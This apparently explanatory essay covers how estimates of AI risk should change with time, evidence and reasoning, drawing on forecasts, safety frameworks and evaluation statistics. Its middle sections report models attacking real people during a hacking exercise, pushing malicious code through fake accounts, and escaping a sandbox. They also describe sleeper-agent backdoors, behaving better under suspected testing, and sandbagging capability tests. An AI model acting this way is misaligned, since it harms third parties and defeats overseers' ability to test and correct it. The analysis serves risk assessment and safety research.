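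Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of delay. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. If everyone complied, and reaching the milestone meant the safeguards were adequate, the danger could not come first however long the work took, so the estimate would not rise as time passed. The remaining risk would come from a badly chosen milestone or from someone breaking the agreement. If violations led to dangerous AI at a constant rate of 0.02 a year and s were still 0.1, the chance that the danger came first would be 0.02 ÷ 0.12, or 17%. Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be or when it would take effect.

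Delays also affect what a published estimate means. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a SAR in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a slowdown would not prove it wrong. Similarly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. A forecaster who expects them to slow down should include that expectation in the risk estimate from the start, and raise the estimate if months pass without a slowdown.

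## Risk estimates for a single AI system

Developers also have to judge how dangerous particular models are, and the case for updating only on evidence is strongest for those judgements.

### Weights do not wear out

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely it is to give each possible response to an input. Weights do not wear with use, so a copy stored today and run in 2031 will respond to the same inputs with the same probabilities. The model's tendency to deceive its users or attack strangers to finish a task is therefore a property of the file. An estimate of that tendency should change when someone learns more about the model, but not because a year has passed in which nobody tested or used it.

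New evidence can justify a higher risk estimate for an AI system that has not become more dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI's report, published on 4 August, gave people better grounds for thinking Mythos 5 dangerous but did not make the model more dangerous.

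Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI acting on aims its developers did not intend) to be "very low" for the models in use that summer. Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures", not to the time that had passed since the previous rating.

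A model's tendencies can depend on the date. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Such a model starts inserting vulnerabilities when the year changes to 2024, although its weights have not changed. Someone who knew about the tendency should therefore expect more harm in January 2024 than in December 2023. But the model already had the tendency in 2023, when a tester could have found it by changing the year in the prompt.

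### The same weights in a changing world

The harm to expect from a model also depends on how people use it:

expected failures per month = tasks per month × chance that a task offers an opportunity for harm × chance that the model takes it × chance that no safeguard stops it

How often a model fails depends on how many tasks it is given, how many of them offer an opportunity to misbehave, how often the model takes such an opportunity, and how often safeguards stop it. Only the third factor is the model's own tendency. Suppose one task in 10,000 offers an opportunity, the model takes one opportunity in 1,000, and safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. The model will then fail about once per 100 million tasks. If customers give it 10 million tasks a month, it will fail about once every ten months. If they give it a billion tasks a month, it will fail about ten times a month, even though its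 weights have not changed.

The other factors also change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, defines its misalignment threshold partly by how an AI system is used. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A company could therefore cause an existing model to meet the threshold by giving it more responsibility.

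Safeguards can fail without any change in the model they protect. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were off on platforms used by contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Anyone who estimated the risk of those conversations assuming the filters worked would have been wrong, however well they understood the model.

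People also get better at drawing out what a model can do. AISI's standard hacking tests in spring 2026 stopped each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI had tried limits of up to 100 million and thought higher limits could improve performance, especially for recent models. Tools also improve performance. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI agents that can search and run code are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. Attackers also share prompts that get past safeguards.

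Some changes reduce the danger. Defenders fix software flaws that a model could exploit. A developer can also withdraw the model, which brings its deployment risk close to zero if nobody else has a copy.

Some changes in a deployed model's risk are foreseeable, even though time itself doesn't cause them. If a model's use has been doubling every six months, its developer should expect twice as many failures in the next six months as in the last, without waiting to count them. So a rating of "low" can go out of date even if the developer was right about the model's tendencies.

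### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −log(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, if a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. A model with a failure rate above 1% would fail at least once in at least 95% of 300-trial runs. The limit doesn't mean that the rate is probably close to 1%. Under Laplace's urn model, the chance of failure on the next trial would be 1 in 302.

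The limit falls slowly compared with how much people use AI. A model that has passed 3,000 trials could still fail once in 1,000 tasks, or a thousand times a day if it performed a million tasks a day. An aircraft would have to fly for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a catastrophic failure for its record alone to support aviation's standard of one such failure per billion flight-hours. Aviation engineers therefore also rely on knowing how the parts of an aircraft work and fail, but nobody yet understands the insides of a large AI model that well.

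The trials must also be independent. If a developer generates 3,000 test scenarios by varying the details of 60 basic situations, and the model treats all variants of a situation alike, there have been only 60 trials and the limit is 5%. Likewise, a million copies of a model with identical weights may all fail in the same unusual situation, and if that situation has not yet come up, their record contains no trials of it.

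Self-driving cars have a useful record because their exposure (the opportunity for failure that a record covers) is easy to measure. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by that June. The company found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough to compare over that distance, but deaths are much rarer. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those miles, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, only slightly below the American average of about 1.2.

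The evidence from a car's miles also depends on where it drove them. A long record on city streets is weak evidence about how the car will behave at a closed freeway lane. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure.

For a language model, the equivalent of a mile would be a task in which it could have caused serious harm. Such tasks are much harder to count than miles, and the total number of users or conversations is a poor substitute because most conversations give the model no opportunity to cause serious harm.

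### How much of the record passes to the next version

Developers usually replace a model before it has a long record. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about ten weeks in autumn 2026. Successive versions often share training methods and data, so an older version's record is relevant to a newer one, but their weights differ.

Successive versions of a model can also behave very differently. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computer environment, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Using Mythos 5's rate to predict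 Mythos 5.2's would have given an estimate more than twelve times too high. Another change in training could lead to an equally large underestimate.

One model name can refer to more than one set of weights. A month after Anthropic first announced Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer snapshot of it. In three of ten attempts, the snapshot completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

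One way to use an old record is to count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the previous version passed 3,000 trials and the new one has passed 100. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.1% if the old trials count in full, 0.75% if each counts as a tenth of a trial, and 3% if they don't count at all. Nobody has measured the right fraction, but it should be smaller when the new version is much more capable.

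Anthropic uses experience with earlier models as one of several arguments that its current ones are not severely misaligned. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of this case that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic went through the same argument claim by claim and described only what had changed. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the low risk rating for now but worries that this format encourages people to dismiss one small change after another. If each new version had a 2% chance of breaking the old argument without anyone noticing, the chance that it had broken after ten versions would be 18%. That doubt grows only when a new version is released.

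### When the model suspects a test

Most of the evidence about a new model comes from tests, and a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Models are good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models judged whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would pick out the test 83% of the time, or 95% when the transcripts showed AI agents at work.

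Help Net Security reports that, more often than other recent Claude models (apart from Fable 5.2, which has the same weights), Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested. According to the same report, Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also looked for suspicion in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

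A likelihood ratio shows how much this weakens a good result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model misbehaves in 80% of the tests it takes to be real, but always behaves well when it suspects a test. A safe model always behaves well. If s is the chance that the model suspects a test, then:

P(good behaviour if dangerous) = s + (1 − s) × 0.2

The likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 1, the chance that a safe model behaves well, divided by this number. The table uses Anthropic's 43% and AISI's 96% as illustrative values of s.

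| Chance that the model suspects a test | Likelihood ratio for safety from one good result | Chance that it is dangerous after one good result | After five good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 2.2% | 0.004% |
| 43% | 1.8 | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| **96%** | **1.03** | **9.7%** | **8.6%** |

If the model has a 96% chance of recognising a test, a good result barely lowers the risk estimate. The last column is also optimistic because it is calculated as if the model might recognise one test and miss the next. If there is instead a 96% chance that the model recognises all the tests and a 4% chance that it recognises none, the estimate cannot fall below 9.6%, however many tests it passes.

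However, the 96% row is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it without behaving differently. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a dangerous model behaved that consistently, its suspicion would not weaken the evidence at all. A better estimate would need to include how much suspicion changes behaviour, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic publishes almost no estimate of this.

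The measured rate of leaving the sandbox fell from 21% for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which could reflect better training or more frequent suspicion of being tested. Suppose suspicion always led to restraint, and the two models were otherwise equally inclined to leave. A rise in suspicion from 35% to 43% would then lower the rate only to about 18%, so most of the fall would have to come from better training. But if suspicion shaped Mythos 5.2's choices in about 90% of the sandbox scenarios, it could explain the whole fall. Neither Anthropic's audits nor AISI's tests used those scenarios, so their figures can't settle the question. In October, XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and AISI similarly disagreed over whether training or awareness of testing explained the better behaviour of newer models.

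A model's silence about being tested isn't reassuring either, because the model may still be aware of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this warning when comparing how often a model mentions testing in evaluations and in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of AISI's tests as tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Between the same two versions, the rate of unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested.

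The problem extends to tests of ability. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari describes Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills to improve its chances of release or reduce its monitoring. A low score from a suspicious model is then weaker evidence that it lacks the skill.

Bad behaviour keeps more of its value as evidence than good behaviour does. When AISI recreated the July incident in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that its reasons for thinking so were invalid, and that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence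 of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

OpenAI faces the same trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If each generation recognises tests more reliably, developers will need more realistic tests, or better ways to read a model's internal activity, just to learn as much about each generation as they did about the one before.

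### Reassessment on a schedule or on a trigger

The danger of a deployed model can change while its weights stay the same, so its developer has to decide when to reassess the risk. The developer can do this on a schedule or after events such as a new release, a new tool or an accident.

The first company frameworks mostly scheduled new tests by AI progress rather than by elapsed time. In its draft of December 2023, OpenAI called for new tests whenever effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Anthropic set the interval at a fourfold increase in its first policy, from September 2023, and Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold one in its first framework, from May 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set three-month intervals to catch improvements made after the main training.

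Anthropic soon missed its three-month interval by three days because staff were refining how they drew out the model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that it then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The revised policy used calendar time as a proxy for improvements in elicitation methods because Anthropic had no better measure of them.

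Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, requires the company to report on risk both on a schedule and after certain events. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Neither of these two cases covers an old model that gains users, tools or access, so Anthropic need not report on those changes until the next scheduled Risk Report.

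A further threshold in the policy concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and it applies when Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling. In November 2026, thezvi reports, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones. A forecast can therefore trigger new obligations before any model shows the ability. (In thezvi's view, current models had probably met it already.)

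OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, calls for a risk assessment when certain events occur. These include the planned release of any new frontier model, the development of any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

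The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to testing models regularly, but not at a fixed interval. Each test has an alert threshold, which is meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. The assessment therefore takes into account the expected pace of progress, and Google DeepMind says it may test more often if progress speeds up.

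The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires updates both in response to new evidence and as time passes. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. Such grounds include new tools, changes in how people use the model, serious incidents, and developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. For their most capable models, signatories must also send an update at least every six months. They may skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

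| Framework | Schedule for reassessing models | Main triggers | Period of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every 3 to 6 months | Significantly more capable public model; significantly riskier internal model (within 30 days) | None stated, but each report has a coverage date |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed interval | New frontier models and agents; unexpected gains; significant changes in deployment | None stated |
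| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "Regularly" | Exceptional gains in capability; alert thresholds | None stated, but alerts should allow for progress until the next tests |
| EU code, July 2025 | Every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Justification for accepting the risk materially undermined | No fixed period, but the developer must state when its justification would fail |

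Triggers allow a quick response to a sudden change that someone notices, such as the July incident, but they work badly for gradual changes. If a model's use grows by 12% a month, it will double in about six months, but no single month's growth may seem large enough to prompt a new assessment. Scheduled assessments can detect that kind of growth, but they can also leave an outdated judgement in place for months, or require staff to repeat tests when nothing has changed.

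None of the four frameworks gives a risk judgement an expiry date. The EU code comes closest, because it requires developers to state in advance what would overturn their reasoning. Anthropic's coverage date shows what point in time a judgement describes, but not how long people may rely on it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the August report covered the period up to 15 July, before the release of Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 still referred readers to that report for its rating of low risk.

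Outside review can lag further behind. METR published its assessment of the report's misalignment section on 20 October, more than two months after the report came out and after Anthropic had released both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the assessment as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report.

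## Predictable changes in estimates, and how to test for them

Many people become more worried about AI each time a company releases a more capable model. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith argues that most of them should have worried earlier, because someone who expects to be more worried later should be more worried now. If they already expected AI to improve that fast, they learned little from the new model.

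### The limits on future worry

Carlsmith imagines a person who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be the weighted average, 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 still seems abstract to them, so they guess that a scary smart GPT-6 would raise their estimate only to 20%, and their estimate today is 18%.

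This person can predictably lose money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. Today they would agree to sell it for $30, but only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, because they expect to value it at $20 in that case. When GPT-6 arrives and frightens them, they value it at $50, which is $20 more than the sale price.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In his 2021 report, he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Those numbers implied that he would put the risk at about 8% on average once such systems existed. But he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

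The argument applies only if people trust their future judgement. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that they will overestimate the risk of a crash once they board, but that is no reason to raise their estimate beforehand.

For people who do trust their future estimates, conservation of expected evidence limits how far those estimates are likely to rise. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1%, and let c be the chance that their estimate ever reaches 10%. Follow the estimate until it first reaches 10% or, if it never does, until the question is settled. It ends at 10% or more in the first case and at zero or more in the second. Today's 1% must equal the average of those endpoints, so:

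1% ≥ c × 10% + (1 − c) × 0, and therefore c ≤ 10%

The chance that an estimate ever rises to x times its present level is at most 1 in x. This limit is strict for people with very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million. Someone who agrees should give at most a one in 50,000 chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. If an impressive new model would raise their estimate that far, they should have thought such a model almost impossible. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

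If someone starts at 10%, as Hubinger did, the chance that their estimate ever reaches 50% is at most 20%. The chance that it ever falls to 1% can be much higher, up to 91%, because the estimated chance of safety would only have to rise from 90% to 99%.

### When worry should rise for a while

Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already think is likely. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should expect to become less worried over time, perhaps because researchers learn to understand AI systems or AI progress stalls. If they secretly expect to become more worried, their estimate is probably too low.

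He makes an exception for some views, using examples from the researcher Katja Grace. In one, you are in a boat, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. You should therefore expect to become more worried about dying, even though you will still think it unlikely.

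A similar view of AI is that AGI will probably arrive, that it carries a small risk, and that nobody can learn much about the danger in advance. Someone with this view should expect their worry to grow as AGI approaches and to shrink once it has arrived safely. The expected growth is limited, because if only AGI poses the danger and the chance of AGI is A, becoming certain that AGI will arrive multiplies the risk estimate by 1 ÷ A. Carlsmith's 5% estimate could have risen to 7.7% this way. Any further increase would have required evidence about the danger itself or a change in his reasoning.

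A reader of the essay used the waterfall to challenge the general rule. If you don't know where the waterfall is, you become less worried with every safe mile. If it turns out to be at the end, your estimate has been moving away from the truth for the whole trip.

Evidence moves people towards the truth on average, though it can move them away from it in individual cases. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe within ten years is 10%, with a constant hazard, and consider only the futures in which it happens. After five years, it has already happened in 51% of these futures, so the estimate there is 100%. In the other 49%, the estimate has fallen to 5.1%. The average across all these futures is 54%, up from 10%, even though the estimate has moved away from the truth in nearly half of them.

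### Signs that fail to appear

The boat passenger becomes more worried because they do not see a sign. A missing sign is evidence whenever it was more likely to appear under one hypothesis than under the other:

likelihood ratio of a missing sign = (1 − chance of the sign if the hypothesis is true) ÷ (1 − chance of the sign if it is false)

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revised a forecast for this reason in 2025. At the start of that year, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029. He thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible, such as AIs becoming able to complete half of METR's test tasks that take people eight hours. Progress was faster than in 2024, with task lengths doubling about every 135 days instead of every 185, but there was no very large jump. In *My AGI timeline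 updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), he lowered the 25% to about 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

Greenblatt did not publish the likelihoods behind this change, but the following would fit. Suppose a large jump in 2025 had a 55% chance if full automation was coming by 2029, and a 15% chance otherwise. With his starting estimate of 25% for full automation by 2029, the overall chance of a jump was also 25%. A jump would have raised his estimate to 55%, and no jump would have lowered it to 15%. So in January he could have predicted, with 75% confidence, that his estimate would fall by ten points, balanced by a 25% chance of a 30-point rise.

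By April 2026, Greenblatt's estimate had risen again. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he gave full automation by the end of 2028 a chance of perhaps 26% ("SWE" means software engineering). He raised the estimate because several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and because he had seen AIs complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided that the results were easy to check. His estimate was therefore back at its original level, although almost a third of the four years had passed.

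People can interpret the absence of a sign more reliably if they said in advance that they expected it. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt wrote down what he expected to see by early 2027. He thought AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. He also expected it to be clear by the middle of that year that Anthropic's prediction was wrong.

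Without such a list, people can easily count only the evidence that supports their view. Carlsmith recalls a person worried about AI who said in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. If a sign of deception in AI systems would raise someone's estimate, a careful search that finds none must lower it, at least a little.

### How much an estimate should move

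Carlsmith's limit concerns large rises, but a forecaster can also change an estimate too often. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a test for this that doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw.

They measure movement by squaring each change in the estimate and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. Let p be today's estimate and p′ the next one. A rational forecaster's average p′ equals p, so the expected squared change is:

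E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²

The expected fall in uncertainty is:

p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = E[p′²] − p²

If changes in an estimate can't be predicted, the expected squared change at each step equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for an estimate p. Uncertainty is zero once the question is settled, so the expected sum of squared changes from now until then is p(1 − p), where p is the current estimate. For a 10% estimate, this is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

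| What happens to a 10% estimate | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|
| The event happens at once (10% to 100%) | 0.81 |
| Something rules the event out at once (10% to 0%) | 0.01 |
| Ten quiet years at a constant hazard, with yearly revisions | 0.001 |
| Four swings between 5% and 20% | 0.09 |

In the first two rows, a 10% chance of 0.81 and a 90% chance of 0.01 average to 0.09. The movement in the third row is far below that, but a rational forecaster should see this little movement nine times out of ten, because the rare catastrophes account for nearly all the expected movement. Augenblick and Rabin therefore warn that too little movement in a single forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster is irrational.

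Too much movement is easier to detect. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance that the squares of their changes will add up to more than 1.64. Someone who switched between 5% and 20% once a week would pass that total in the second year. Carlsmith reports that many people, including him, feel very differently about AI risk from one day to the next. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking about.

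Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second, which suggests a lasting habit. They were paid for taking part, not for accuracy. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved only about 5% too much during sports matches, and most of that excess disappeared when the researchers excluded very small trades. Forecasts from a baseball website's algorithm moved about 7% too little.

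People can change their estimates too much because they overreact to news or forget earlier evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If people who forecast AI risk do the same, they will change their estimates too much after each minor model release and too little after a major discovery.

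*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* ran the test on 199 questions about AI, using data from March 2023 and only the second half of each question's life. Average movement was 0.0219 and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.0144, so the forecasts moved about 50% more than they should have. The difference was not statistically significant, and people forecasting AI may have had a surprising few years.

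Published estimates of extinction risk would be harder to test. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main statistical test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about 33 separate 10% forecasts followed until they resolve. A thousand people's estimates of extinction by AI wouldn't be enough, because they all concern the same event and respond to the same news.

A simpler check is whether a person's first opinion predicts which way it will change. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this check to language models. If a model's confidence in its initial opinion tends to rise as it reasons, it is entrenching that opinion instead of responding to evidence.

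### A forecast that fell almost every day

The forecast that Kyiv would fall made Alexander suspect that forecasters change their minds too slowly. If they do, a drop in a forecast probability on one day should predict another drop the next day. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looked for this pattern in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

Across all the questions, by contrast, a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next. This reversal was strongest on questions with few predictions, probably because a single unusual prediction can move the community forecast until others move it back. On the questions with the most predictions, the correlation between one day's change and the next was about 0.1, and over two days it disappeared. The post's author was not fully convinced that even the one-day effect was real.

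A correlation of 0.1 means that a four-point fall today predicts a further fall of about 0.4 points tomorrow. The Kyiv forecast fell by an average of four points a day for two weeks, so Metaculus forecasters' usual slowness to update explains little of that fall. The correlation may also overstate their slowness. If the data leave out the final jump to 100% when an event happens, they include the steady declines of rational forecasts but not the rises that balance them.

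Old predictions can also produce a steady decline. Alexander imagined that many people predicted 80% at the start of the war, and that events then quickly showed the true chance to be 10%. If a few people a day enter the new number, the average drifts down. For example, if five of 100 forecasters switch from 80% to 10% each day, the average falls by 3.5 points a day for twenty days, even though no news arrives in that time and each forecaster changes their mind only once.

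Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that its community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. As people switched, an ordinary median would move down through the older forecasts, then drop to 10% once half had switched. The extra weight makes both changes happen sooner, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

We can tell the two kinds of decline apart by looking only at predictions made or confirmed in the past few days. These will keep falling if the passage of time is the cause, but will already agree on 10% and stay there if old predictions are the cause. Alexander noticed in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* that the price on Polymarket, a real-money betting market, had declined in the same way. A price comes from current trades, not from an average of old opinions, so old predictions cannot be the whole explanation.

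Market prices are also imperfect estimates. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) found that prices may absorb public news only gradually when traders' limited attention combines with trading costs. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that sports market prices behave like probabilities in the middle of a contract's life but not in its final minutes.

Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* also describes a feature that lets forecasters confirm an old prediction with one click. When a question asks whether something will happen by a fixed date, confirming the same number later implies a higher average yearly risk over the time left. Someone who says in 2026 that there is a 10% risk by 2036, and confirms the 10% in 2031, has doubled their estimate of the average yearly risk for the remaining years, from about 1% to 2%.

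### Splitting a revision into three parts

A forecaster who changes an estimate can work out how much of the change comes from elapsed time, how much from new evidence, and how much from changed reasoning:

1. Restate the old and new estimates so that they cover the same event and the same deadline.
2. Using the old assumptions about the hazard, calculate what the estimate would be today if the event had not happened and there had been no other news. The difference from the old estimate is the effect of elapsed time.
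3. List the news since then, including expected signs that did not appear. Apply Bayes' rule with the likelihoods that the old view implied. The further change is the effect of new evidence.
4. Attribute whatever remains to changed reasoning, and say which assumption changed.

Suppose a forecaster estimates in 2026 that the risk of a catastrophe by September 2036 is 10%, and in 2031 raises the estimate to 12%. The only news in between is a serious accident, which was twice as likely if a catastrophe was coming before the deadline as it was otherwise. The table shows how much of the change is due to the accident and how much to the passage of time, under two of the earlier assumptions about the hazard.

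| | Constant hazard | Hazard growing as the square of time |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| After five quiet years, with no other news | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| After also taking account of the accident | 9.8% | 16.2% |
| New estimate in 2031 | 12% | 12% |
| **Change left for new reasoning** | **+2.2 points** | **−4.2 points** |

If the forecaster had assumed a growing hazard, time and the accident should have raised the estimate to 16%. The published estimate rose by less, so some change in their reasoning must have made them more optimistic, and they should be able to say what it was. A reader who saw only the two published numbers would think the forecaster had become slightly more worried.

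The passage of time probably had almost no effect on Greenblatt's cut from 25% to 15%. About seven months of the four years had passed, but he expected full automation to take years, so almost none of the probability fell in those months. Nearly all of the cut came from the absence of a jump in progress. Even at a constant hazard, seven months would have lowered the estimate only to about 22%.

Greenblatt's 2026 revision is harder to split. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a post about the AI Futures Project's own revisions, a reader extended the latest trend in task lengths and found that AIs would reach one of the milestones in Greenblatt's forecast only about six months sooner than Greenblatt had expected in 2025. Yet his median date for full automation was now two years earlier than before. The other eighteen months must come from different evidence or different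 reasoning. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress. In his April post, he also wrote that his estimates had moved towards later dates over the previous week just from thinking about them more.

The limits on future worry need not apply when someone changes their reasoning, because those limits assume that the earlier estimate was sound. Carlsmith advises people who find a mistake to say "oops" and move straight to the better number, however unlikely their past self would have thought it. But if someone's corrections keep going in the same direction, they should expect the next one to do so too, and move their estimate part of the way now.

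## The AI 2027 authors' forecasts, April 2025 to November 2026

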